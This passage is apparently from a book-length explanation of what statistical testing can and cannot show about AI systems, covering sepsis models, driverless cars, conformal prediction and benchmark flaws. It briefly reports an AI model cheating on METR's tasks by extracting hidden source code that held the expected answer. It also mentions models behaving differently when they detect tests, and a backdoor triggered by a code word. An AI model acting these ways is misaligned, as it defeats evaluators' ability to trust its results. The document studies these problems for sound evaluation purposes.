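The natural logarithm of 40 is 3.69, so with 10,000 cases δ is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model gets 97% of the cases right, its accuracy is probably between 95.6% and 98.4%. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so it applies equally to a short list of rules and a network with a trillion parameters.

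Greater precision requires many more cases, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of their number. A margin of 0.14 points takes a million cases. Even that margin is too wide to distinguish a model that fails once in a thousand cases from one that fails once in a billion.

### When a test finds no failures

If a model fails on a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is about 3/*n*, this chance is 5%. Testers who see no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/*n*.

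After 10,000 cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is three in 10,000. This may be good enough for a system that reads scans in one hospital. A chatbot that passed the same test and then answered 100 million questions a day could still fail 30,000 times a day.

Showing by testing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours requires about three billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take one unit some 340,000 years. A thousand units running side by side would need about 340 years.

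The rule also requires the trials to be independent and the testers to notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, discuss a company that has recorded about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to count each hour as a trial. The hours are not independent, because the operating system keeps information in memory from one hour to the next. At best, each whole run from start-up to shutdown is one trial, so the company has far fewer trials than hours. Failures can also be hard to notice. For example, a hospital may not learn for two years that its software missed a cancer.

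### Software that must almost never fail

In 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, applied this kind of arithmetic to flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They treated software failures as random because a program's inputs arrive unpredictably and nobody can tell when one will trigger a hidden fault. They assumed that every input has the same small chance of triggering a fault.

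One example is a system that may fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to occur with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A single failure would also be very weak evidence about the rate.

The one exception is a program that testers can give inputs much faster than it receives them in use. If it receives one input a day in use and testers can try ten new ones a second, the same test takes about 16 months. Butler and Finelli doubt that faster testing helps with flight control, where a program handles at least ten inputs a second. It could help with software that reads stored images, although a hospital would soon run out of scans with known diagnoses.

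A reliability growth model, which predicts a program's future failure rate from how quickly it has improved so far, may still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over five repairs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once developers had removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

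In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Bev Littlewood (2000) explains why improvement slows down. Frequent faults tend to appear first. The remaining ones take longer to find, and removing each of them helps less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Littlewood adds that the last repair may have introduced a new fault. He therefore recommends treating a repaired program as new and counting only the time it has run since the repair. This advice is especially relevant to neural networks, because retraining a network to correct one mistake may change all of its parameters.

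Redundancy can make failures much rarer, but it helps less when the redundant programs fail on the same inputs. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, and a computer goes with the majority. If each version fails independently on one run in a million, at least two will fail together on only about three runs in a trillion. But in 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. Networks trained on the same mammograms would probably miss some of the same unusual tumours.

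Redundant versions usually fail less often than a single one. To find out how much less, testers have to measure how often the versions fail together. For a system that must almost never fail, that measurement takes as long as testing the whole system would.

### Modest targets

Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also published an argument about these limits in 1993. Suppose testers know nothing about a system's failure rate, so they treat all rates as equally plausible, and then see it run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it will survive another *s* hours is *t* / (*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a billion more.

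The same arithmetic shows that testing is more practical when the target is less extreme. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, software shuts down the reactor in an emergency. The safety argument relied on the software failing at most once in 1,000 demands. About 4,600 demands without a failure would show this with 99% confidence, and about 46,000 would show a rate of at most one in 10,000. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of the larger size after regulators had licensed the software.

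Ladkin and Littlewood think engineers should routinely show that safety software meets its reliability target, but know of very few cases in which anyone has done so adequately. Many uses of trained models have targets in this range. To show that its software misses at most one large tumour in 1,000, a hospital needs to test it on about 3,000 scans of large tumours with no misses. Collecting that many scans is difficult, but a group of hospitals could do it.

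### What prior evidence adds

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, and they can use Bayes' rule to combine that knowledge with the test result. They give each possible failure rate a starting probability, multiply it by the chance that a system with that rate would pass the test, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose engineers think that a new system has one of three failure rates, and it then runs for 10,000 hours without failing:

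| Failure rate | Probability before the test | Chance of passing | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per billion hours | 50% | 99.999% | 55.8% |
| One per million hours | 40% | 99.0% | 44.2% |
| One per thousand hours | 10% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |

The test practically rules out the worst rate, but it hardly distinguishes between the other two, because a system with either rate would almost certainly have passed. If the engineers need a rate of one failure per billion hours, they are only slightly more confident than before that the system achieves it, and another 10,000 hours without a failure would make little difference. Littlewood and Strigini concluded more generally that people can be almost certain of extreme reliability after a short test only if they were almost certain before it.

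Understanding the design can provide that earlier confidence. If engineers could show that this design cannot have the faults that would cause one failure per million hours, they could reasonably move most of the 40% to the top row. A proof, or long experience with very similar systems, might justify the same change. But engineers can also put a made-up starting probability into Bayes' rule, and a short test will not correct it. New kinds of neural network have no established record of failure rates, so engineers have little basis for a confident starting probability.

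Littlewood gives an example in which understanding one part of a system supports a claim that no test could. Sizewell's main safety program has about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. Suppose the main program fails on one demand in 10,000, and engineers who have studied the backup think there is a 1% chance that it contains any flaw at all. In the worst case, a flawed backup fails whenever the main program does. The chance that both fail is then

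> 1/10,000 × 1/100 = one in a million

The calculation assumes that whether the backup has a flaw is unrelated to whether the main program fails. Littlewood finds this more plausible than assuming that two complicated programs fail independently. The main program could be an opaque network, since its figure comes from testing. The 1% figure for the backup has to come from people who understand it, which is possible because the backup is simple.

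### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

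Any death during testing raises the number of miles required, and showing that self-driving cars are *safer* than human drivers takes many more miles. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe enough before release through test driving alone.

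*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much road driving adds to existing confidence in a driverless car, because nobody puts one on the road without many earlier precautions. The post describes research that redid the calculation this way. Strong claims were still hard to prove, and the result depended heavily on the earlier confidence.

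Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, reports that its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and that they travel more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). At that rate, they probably passed 275 million early in July.

But people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and killed a person. The taxi was not at fault, but the human figure of 1.09 also includes deaths regardless of who was at fault. With one death, the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles to meet Kalra and Paddock's standard, and with two, about 578 million. Waymo's comparison with human drivers groups deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show how the cars compare on deaths alone.

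The evidence on less rare crashes is much stronger:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers in the same areas |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any airbag opened | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The first row represents about three crashes in 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, and chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. From these figures, one can be 95% confident that the underlying rate is below 0.03 crashes per million miles.

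Waymo made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that US regulators require, and it publishes the data so that others can check the results. The comparison involves some judgement. For example, many crashes between human drivers are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate for reported injuries. It does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

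The miles also come from many versions of the software. If Waymo restarted the count after every change, as Littlewood advised, it would have to leave one version unchanged for about 16 months to reach 275 million miles at the present rate. Instead, the company makes a safety case before it releases a version and uses the crash data afterwards to check whether its process works. This is sensible, but the argument for the latest version then depends partly on a judgement that the changes were harmless.

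### Using a test set more than once

Developers usually test more than one version of a model. Testing several widens the margin of error only a little if they are all fixed in advance, as with the bound for choosing among many candidates. The guarantee weakens much more when developers use each score to decide what to try next, because later versions can fit chance features of the test set.

In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme way to raise a test score without learning anything. Suppose a test consists of 10,000 yes-or-no questions with random answers, and a competitor can submit guesses and see the scores. She submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Each scores about 50%, some slightly more and some slightly less. She reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then answers each question by majority vote across the sets. This scores about 60% on the test,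 although she would get only 50% on new questions.

Honest developers do less damage than this. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred machine-learning competitions in which entrants could see their scores on one part of the test data while the organisers kept another part hidden. Most showed little sign that the visible scores had become misleading. This is reassuring about ordinary practice, but the mathematical guarantee still does not apply.

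### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

A doctor cannot tell from a model's average accuracy how sure to be about the scan in front of her. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, helps a little. The model gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the method makes the sets large enough to include the right answer at a chosen average rate.

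Suppose a model looks at lumps on scans and gives a probability to each of three diagnoses: cyst, benign tumour and cancer. A hospital wants the sets to include the right diagnosis 80% of the time. It takes nine scans with known diagnoses and notes the probability that the model gave to the right one each time:

> 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.77, 0.70, 0.62, 0.45, 0.20

The eighth-highest number is 0.45, so the hospital will include in the set every diagnosis the model gives at least 0.45. If the model gives a new patient's scan 0.90 for a cyst, the set contains only "cyst". If it gives 0.49 for a benign tumour and 0.47 for cancer, the set contains both.

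The guarantee holds because the new patient and the nine earlier ones come from the same population. Before anyone looks at the scans, each of the ten is equally likely to be the one whose right diagnosis gets the lowest probability, the second lowest, and so on. The new patient's set leaves out the right diagnosis only if she ranks in the lowest two, and the chance of that is two in ten. The argument works for any model, but a bad one will often produce sets that contain all three diagnoses, which don't narrow down what the patient has.

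The 80% is an average over patients, so a woman whose set contains only "cyst" cannot conclude that she has an 80% chance of having a cyst. If one lump in ten is cancer, the sets could include the right diagnosis for 89% of the other patients and for none of those with cancer, and the average would still be 80%. The hospital can prevent this by choosing a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, if it has enough scans of each. But no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual patient without further assumptions.

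The 80% is also an average over every choice of nine scans the hospital might have made, and an unlucky choice could produce a much lower rate. With 1,000 scans, the actual rate would usually be within three points of 80%. But to guarantee sets that miss the right answer at most once in a million times, the hospital would need about a million scans with known diagnoses. With fewer, the method can meet that guarantee only by including every diagnosis every time.

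### Extrapolating to rare failures of language models

Developers of language models want to know about failures that are too rare to appear in their tests but will happen once millions of people use the model. Counting failures discards information, because a question with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a dangerous answer usually counts as a pass, just like a question with no chance of producing one.

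In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed measuring the chance that each test question will produce a failure, and found that the highest chance in a set of questions rises predictably as the set grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a poison, the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 100,000, and the riskiest of 10,000 has one in 10,000. If the pattern continued, the riskiest of a million questions would have a chance of one in 100. Jones and colleagues successfully forecast the risk of behaviour that included helping with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

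Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a narrower problem in the same year, using transformers small enough to check the answers. They chose outputs that the models produced on between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and measured the true rates with more than four billion runs. They then tried to estimate those rates from far fewer runs. In one approach, they extrapolated from the network's internal values on ordinary inputs to the unusual values that would produce the rare output. In another, called importance sampling, they searched for inputs that made the output more likely and then corrected for how unusual those inputs were. Both approaches gave better estimates than simply counting how often the output appeared, and importance sampling gave the best.

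These methods can address much rarer failures than the rule of three can, but they rely on an assumption that testing cannot confirm. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to expect a formula that is accurate for moderately rare failures to remain accurate for extremely rare ones. For instance, a language model might misbehave only when a question contains a particular code word, perhaps because someone tampered with its training data. Ordinary test questions would then show no rising trend to extrapolate, however many the developers asked. To anticipate the failure, they would have to find the tampered data or the part of the network that responds to the word.

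## Whether test conditions represent use

The rule of three and the other limits on testing assume that test cases come from the conditions of use. In practice, people often use a model on some kinds of case that nobody tested. Suppose a scan reader is right 99% of the time on images from the X-ray machines its developers tested. A hospital then uses it on a mix of images, 5% of which come from a different machine. Nobody knows how the software handles those images, so a guarantee has to allow for it getting all of them wrong:

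> 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.9405

The guaranteed accuracy falls from 99% to about 94%, so the hospital has to allow for about six times as many errors. The software may do much better than this, and its accuracy would be 99.05% if it got every image from the new machine right. But a million more tests on the old machines would not narrow the range between 94.05% and 99.05%.

Untested cases matter even more when failures must be rare. To guarantee at most one failure in 1,000 cases, the hospital would have to limit untested kinds to one case in 1,000, even if the software never failed on the rest. The calculation also assumes that someone knows the share of untested cases, which is hard to estimate when nobody has listed the kinds of cases.

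### What a claim of robustness has to specify

A hospital can reduce the untested share by finding out which changes the software tolerates. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) defines robustness by four elements that a robustness claim must specify: a *target*, which should stay stable; a *modifier*, which may change; a *domain*, the range of changes covered; and a *tolerance*, the largest acceptable effect on the target. For the scan reader, the claim might be that sensitivity (the target) will change by no more than three percentage points (the tolerance) if the hospital replaces its X-ray machine (the modifier) with any of four listed models (the domain).

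The hospital can test this claim on images from all four machines. The result will not apply to a fifth machine, or to one of the four after its detector wears out.

Freiesleben and Grote take their idea of a change from Woodward, so a robustness claim is about what would happen if someone intervened on the modifier. Evidence for the claim therefore also explains a little of the system's behaviour. A hospital that has shown that sensitivity hardly depends on which of four machines is used knows something about the software that a single accuracy figure does not show.

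In principle, developers could check statistically whether the images in use resemble the test images. Freiesleben and Grote note that this takes vast amounts of data for inputs as complex as images, so developers mostly rely on their knowledge of the field to justify assuming that the two sets are similar.

### How conditions change

Some distribution shifts happen without anyone reacting to the model. During development, one model detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as accurately as certified specialists. In clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many photographs because staff had taken them in poor light. The symptoms of a disease can also change. A dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020, but by the end of 2022 they were less common among people with the newer variants. Developers can prepare for such shifts by testing in several places and retraining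 the model from time to time.

Using a model can also change the cases it is applied to. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that uses a model to decide which COVID-19 patients to treat first. If patients who distrust algorithms go elsewhere, the model will be used on a different group from the one it was trained on. People who want a loan may also make small financial transactions just to raise their credit scores. A test on past records cannot reveal these shifts, because the people in those records were not reacting to the model. Developers can retrain on the new data, but people may then react to the retrained model. Mathematicians have shown that this cycle can stabilize, though only under demanding conditions.

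Some people change the inputs deliberately. An attacker can add invisible noise to a photograph of a harmless mole and make a model classify the mole as cancerous with high confidence. Attackers do not always need a copy of the model, since an attack that works on one network often works on another. Existing defences tend to work only against certain attacks.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

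Changes like these can also affect two models differently even if they had the same test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out tests but behave differently in use.

A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose that a model scores scans using two features, the density of white specks, *A*, and the brightness of the image, *B*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In all the training and test images, *A* and *B* happen to be equal. The model calculates

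> score = *wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*

where training sets the weight *w*. Since *A* equals *B*, every value of *w* gives the same scores, and no held-out test from this data can show which value the model has. Then the hospital buys a machine that produces darker images. For a woman with many specks, *A* is 0.9 and *B* is now 0.2. A model with *w* = 1 gives her a score of 0.9, and a model with *w* = 0 gives her 0.2. Which model the hospital has may depend on the random numbers that the developers used to start the training.

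D'Amour and colleagues found this effect in real networks. They trained sets of image classifiers with the same data and method and changed only the random starting point. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on altered ones, such as pixelated photographs. The researchers also found that models that read photographs of the eye differed on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

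A shortcut is a fault in one model, whereas underspecification means that the same process may produce some models with the fault and others without it. If a company retrains its scan reader, earlier experiments on the effect of a new machine may no longer apply, even if the average score is unchanged. D'Amour and colleagues recommend extra tests designed around what each application requires. In the example, darkening the test images would distinguish the two models.

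### The Epic sepsis model

A test can also fail to represent use because it counts the wrong thing as a right answer. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software many American hospitals use to keep patient records, released a model to predict sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and a high score could trigger an alert.

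*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. At the alert level tested, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total), and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

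University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. The company used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, but hospitals need to find patients whose sepsis clinicians have not yet recognised. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

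The model was a form of logistic regression, the readable method that the pneumonia researchers chose, so unreadable steps were not the problem, although Epic owned the model and hospitals could not freely inspect it. Its inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who saw that these orders raised the score might well have asked how useful an alert would be after somebody had ordered treatment. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped explanations would help people notice faults of this kind. A test that ignored alerts raised after treatment had begun also revealed the fault.

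The model's performance also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of the model's first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees and which each hospital group can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the first version at every site. For each site, they also found the score at which the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed:

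| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The model seems to work best on patients who already have sepsis when they arrive, and less well in hospitals that treat more complicated illnesses.

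The last column gives an example of a kind of case that was not tested. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out people who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of the total if the excluded cases count as missed.

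The measured performance of a sepsis model still depends heavily on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the model on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in and around Boston. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.85 under the definition for public-health monitoring, 0.89 under the one common in research and 0.94 under one based on the government's rules for judging hospital quality. A hospital that sees a reported AUC of 0.94 needs to know which definition the researchers used.

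According to Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the study that found it missed most cases.

### When nobody can list the uses

A hospital that buys a sepsis model can say what it will use the model for, but people use a general-purpose language model to write code, check contracts, plan holidays and do much else that its developers never considered. Developers cannot draw a random sample from uses that do not exist yet, so they test abilities such as "reasoning" or "coding" and expect a model with one of these abilities to apply it to other tasks.

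This expectation depends on construct validity. In psychology, a test has construct validity if it accurately measures the general ability it is meant to measure. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, illustrates how a test can fail this standard with the example of Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse had learned to stop tapping when he saw the questioner's expression change.

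The horse Clever Hans would have scored well on any number of sums if his questioners knew the answers, and a guarantee limited to such questioners would have been correct. But anyone who took the score as a measure of arithmetical ability would have wrongly expected him to succeed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

Mitchell's group looked for similar gaps in language models. In their simple puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The group also asked solvers to state the rule in words. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. This suggests that accuracy overstated the models' grasp of the concepts, but the evidence is indirect because a model may state one rule and use another.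 Newer models may do better.

### What a score describes

Three cases from 2026 show how much besides a model's ability can affect its score.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports. A model receives the report and the code, edits the code, and succeeds if the edited code passes tests that the model has not seen. By February the best score was 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. For example, some tests required a function name that the problem did not mention.

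That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every other problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so progress beyond that point would be suspicious. The auditors also questioned models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce specific details of some problems or their solutions, which it must have seen in training. One OpenAI model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible without such knowledge. A high score therefore partly reflects what was in the training data, and the faulty tests can also make a score too low. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks scores on it, carries the label "Flawed".

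On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, one model's score depended heavily on the software around it. The benchmark consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, and scores depend partly on how few moves a player needs compared with people. A program called a harness shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and manages its memory. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark and is separate from the Alignment Research Center, published results for the same model with two harnesses in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, Astra's best score was 62.7%. With a harness that also kept its hidden reasoning between moves and summarised long conversations, its best score was 99.9%.

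Those two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasoned. When both runs used the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for almost the whole gap. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results support its finding.

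Each score describes a model together with a harness. The standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies' models, while the harness with memory features is more informative for someone who will use Astra with those features. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Neither harness shows how Astra handles open-ended work. ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

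With the third result, the difficulty was deciding what counts as a success. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains, this is not how long the model can keep running. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

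| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure |

R&D World reports the middle estimate and METR's view that none of the three is a robust measurement. A company that wants to hand over work should count cheating as failure, because it needs the work done properly. But the first row does not show how hard a task Sol *could* do honestly, since the model might have succeeded if it had not cheated. Leaving those attempts out removes much of the evidence about long tasks. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. The horizon therefore reflects both what the model can do and whether it follows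 the rules when given particular instructions.

Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. If they do behave differently, test results do not support conclusions about real use, however many cases the test covers, because the behaviour depends on whether the model detects a test.

### Scales of difficulty and ability

Some researchers want tests to show why a model succeeds or fails, so that people can predict how it will do on tasks outside the test. The most developed attempt is by Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each rubric's levels start at 0, for no demand, and rise to 5 or more. A language model applied the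 rubrics to thousands of questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's.

They then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and each scale, they plotted how often the model succeeded as the demand rose, and measured its ability as the level of demand at which it succeeded half the time. METR's time horizon uses the same idea with a single scale, the time a task takes a person.

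Suppose a clinic wants help calculating children's drug doses. It rates a typical question at level 3 for medical knowledge and level 2 for calculation. A model with an ability of 4.1 in medical knowledge and 3.5 in calculation will probably do well. A question about a very rare disease might need level 5 knowledge, and the clinic should expect the model to fail more often than not. The clinic can make both forecasts even if nobody has tested the model on drug doses.

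The researchers trained a separate program to make such forecasts from the ratings. It predicted success on individual questions better than programs that worked directly from the text. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen before, where ordinary test scores are weakest. The ratings also help check construct validity, because they show when a benchmark requires abilities other than the one it is named for.

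The method's forecasts were less accurate for unfamiliar benchmarks than for familiar ones. Most of the questions have short answers that a program can mark, so the results may not apply to a model that works for hours on a task. The ratings come from a language model, and its understanding of the rubrics needs checking. Two questions can also have identical ratings even if an attacker has tampered with one of them.

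Whether the scales explain a model's behaviour depends on how much an explanation has to cover. Like Durand and Lesley's propeller curves, they can be used to answer some of Woodward's what-if questions, such as how the success rate would change if a question needed more knowledge. But Durand and Lesley changed one quantity at a time, whereas Zhou and colleagues mostly compared existing questions that differ in many ways at once. Questions that need more knowledge may also be longer or more oddly worded. Researchers could strengthen the explanation by rewriting questions so that only one demand changes. Even then, the scales would explain success in terms of a question's demands and would not show what happens inside the model.

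Hernández-Orallo and six co-authors have since argued for using such profiles more widely. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), they proposed in *Science* in August that evaluators ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, instead of ranking all systems on a single scale.

### Monitoring after release

Some changes will be unexpected however good the tests are, so people also need to monitor a model's performance in use. Monitoring has the great advantage of using real cases. It works best when the right answer soon becomes known and someone records it, as with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found about 240 sepsis cases a week by the research definition, and at one cut-off the model caught 82% of them. With that many cases, chance would usually move the weekly figure by two or three percentage points, so a fall of ten points would stand out within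 a week, but by then the model would have missed about 24 more patients than usual.

Monitoring can also mislead when a model affects the records used to judge it. The research definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor has ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, and the alert may then be counted as correct even if the patient did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues warned in 2026 that this could have inflated their accuracy figures, and noted that the problem has no standard solution. They thought the effect was probably small, since recorded sepsis rates had not changed and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

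Dutta and colleagues avoided it by running the model silently. For more than five months the model scored every adult patient in their hospitals, but doctors did not see the scores. The researchers checked its accuracy each week and found no decline. A silent run tests a model with the hospital's real patients, equipment and record-keeping without putting anyone at risk from a wrong alert. It cannot show how doctors will respond to the alerts. It also becomes difficult once a hospital depends on a model, which is why Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently.

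For general-purpose models, monitoring is harder because nobody records the right answer to most questions. A person who receives a wrong but plausible answer may never complain. Developers can check samples of conversations, but the most serious failures are unacceptable even once.

Predictions made before release can help people decide what to monitor. Hospitals with Epic's second model know that it is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count. They can track how long their laboratories take to return blood counts and, if the wait grows, screen new patients by other means before the model misses more cases.

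## Whether explanations of trained models are accurate enough to rely on

Three of the four views on relying on a model need explanations. Critics of the testing view want them to expose faults that nobody thought to test for. Researchers who hope to derive guarantees need an account of the model's mechanism to calculate from. People who write assurance cases use explanations to support particular claims, such as that a scan-reading model's scores do not depend on labels in the margin. An explanation is useful for these purposes only if it is faithful, meaning it matches what the model computes. An unfaithful explanation can do more harm than none, because a hospital that believes it may stop looking for the real fault.

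### How researchers explain a finished model

A few models are readable by design, but most explanations of neural networks come from a separate procedure run after training. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced one such procedure, LIME, in 2016. To explain a single decision, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by blanking out patches of an image, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that one image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

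Suppose that a network's score for a scan is the square of the density of white specks, *x*, which runs from 0 to 1. Near a scan with a density of 0.2, the best straight-line approximation is

> score ≈ 0.4*x* − 0.04

At a density of 0.25, the line gives 0.060 and the network's score is 0.0625. At 0.9, the line gives 0.32 but the network's score is 0.81. The line approximates the network's score well only for scans like the one it was built for.

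Saliency maps, which DeGrave and colleagues used on X-rays, come in several kinds. The simplest shows the gradient, or how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Other methods modify this calculation to get clearer pictures. Guided backpropagation discards negative influences as it works back through the network, and Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap from one of the last layers.

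Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious. Researchers try to identify what a network's internal quantities represent and how the network combines them, and they test their explanation by changing those quantities and observing the effect on the output.

### Simple stand-ins

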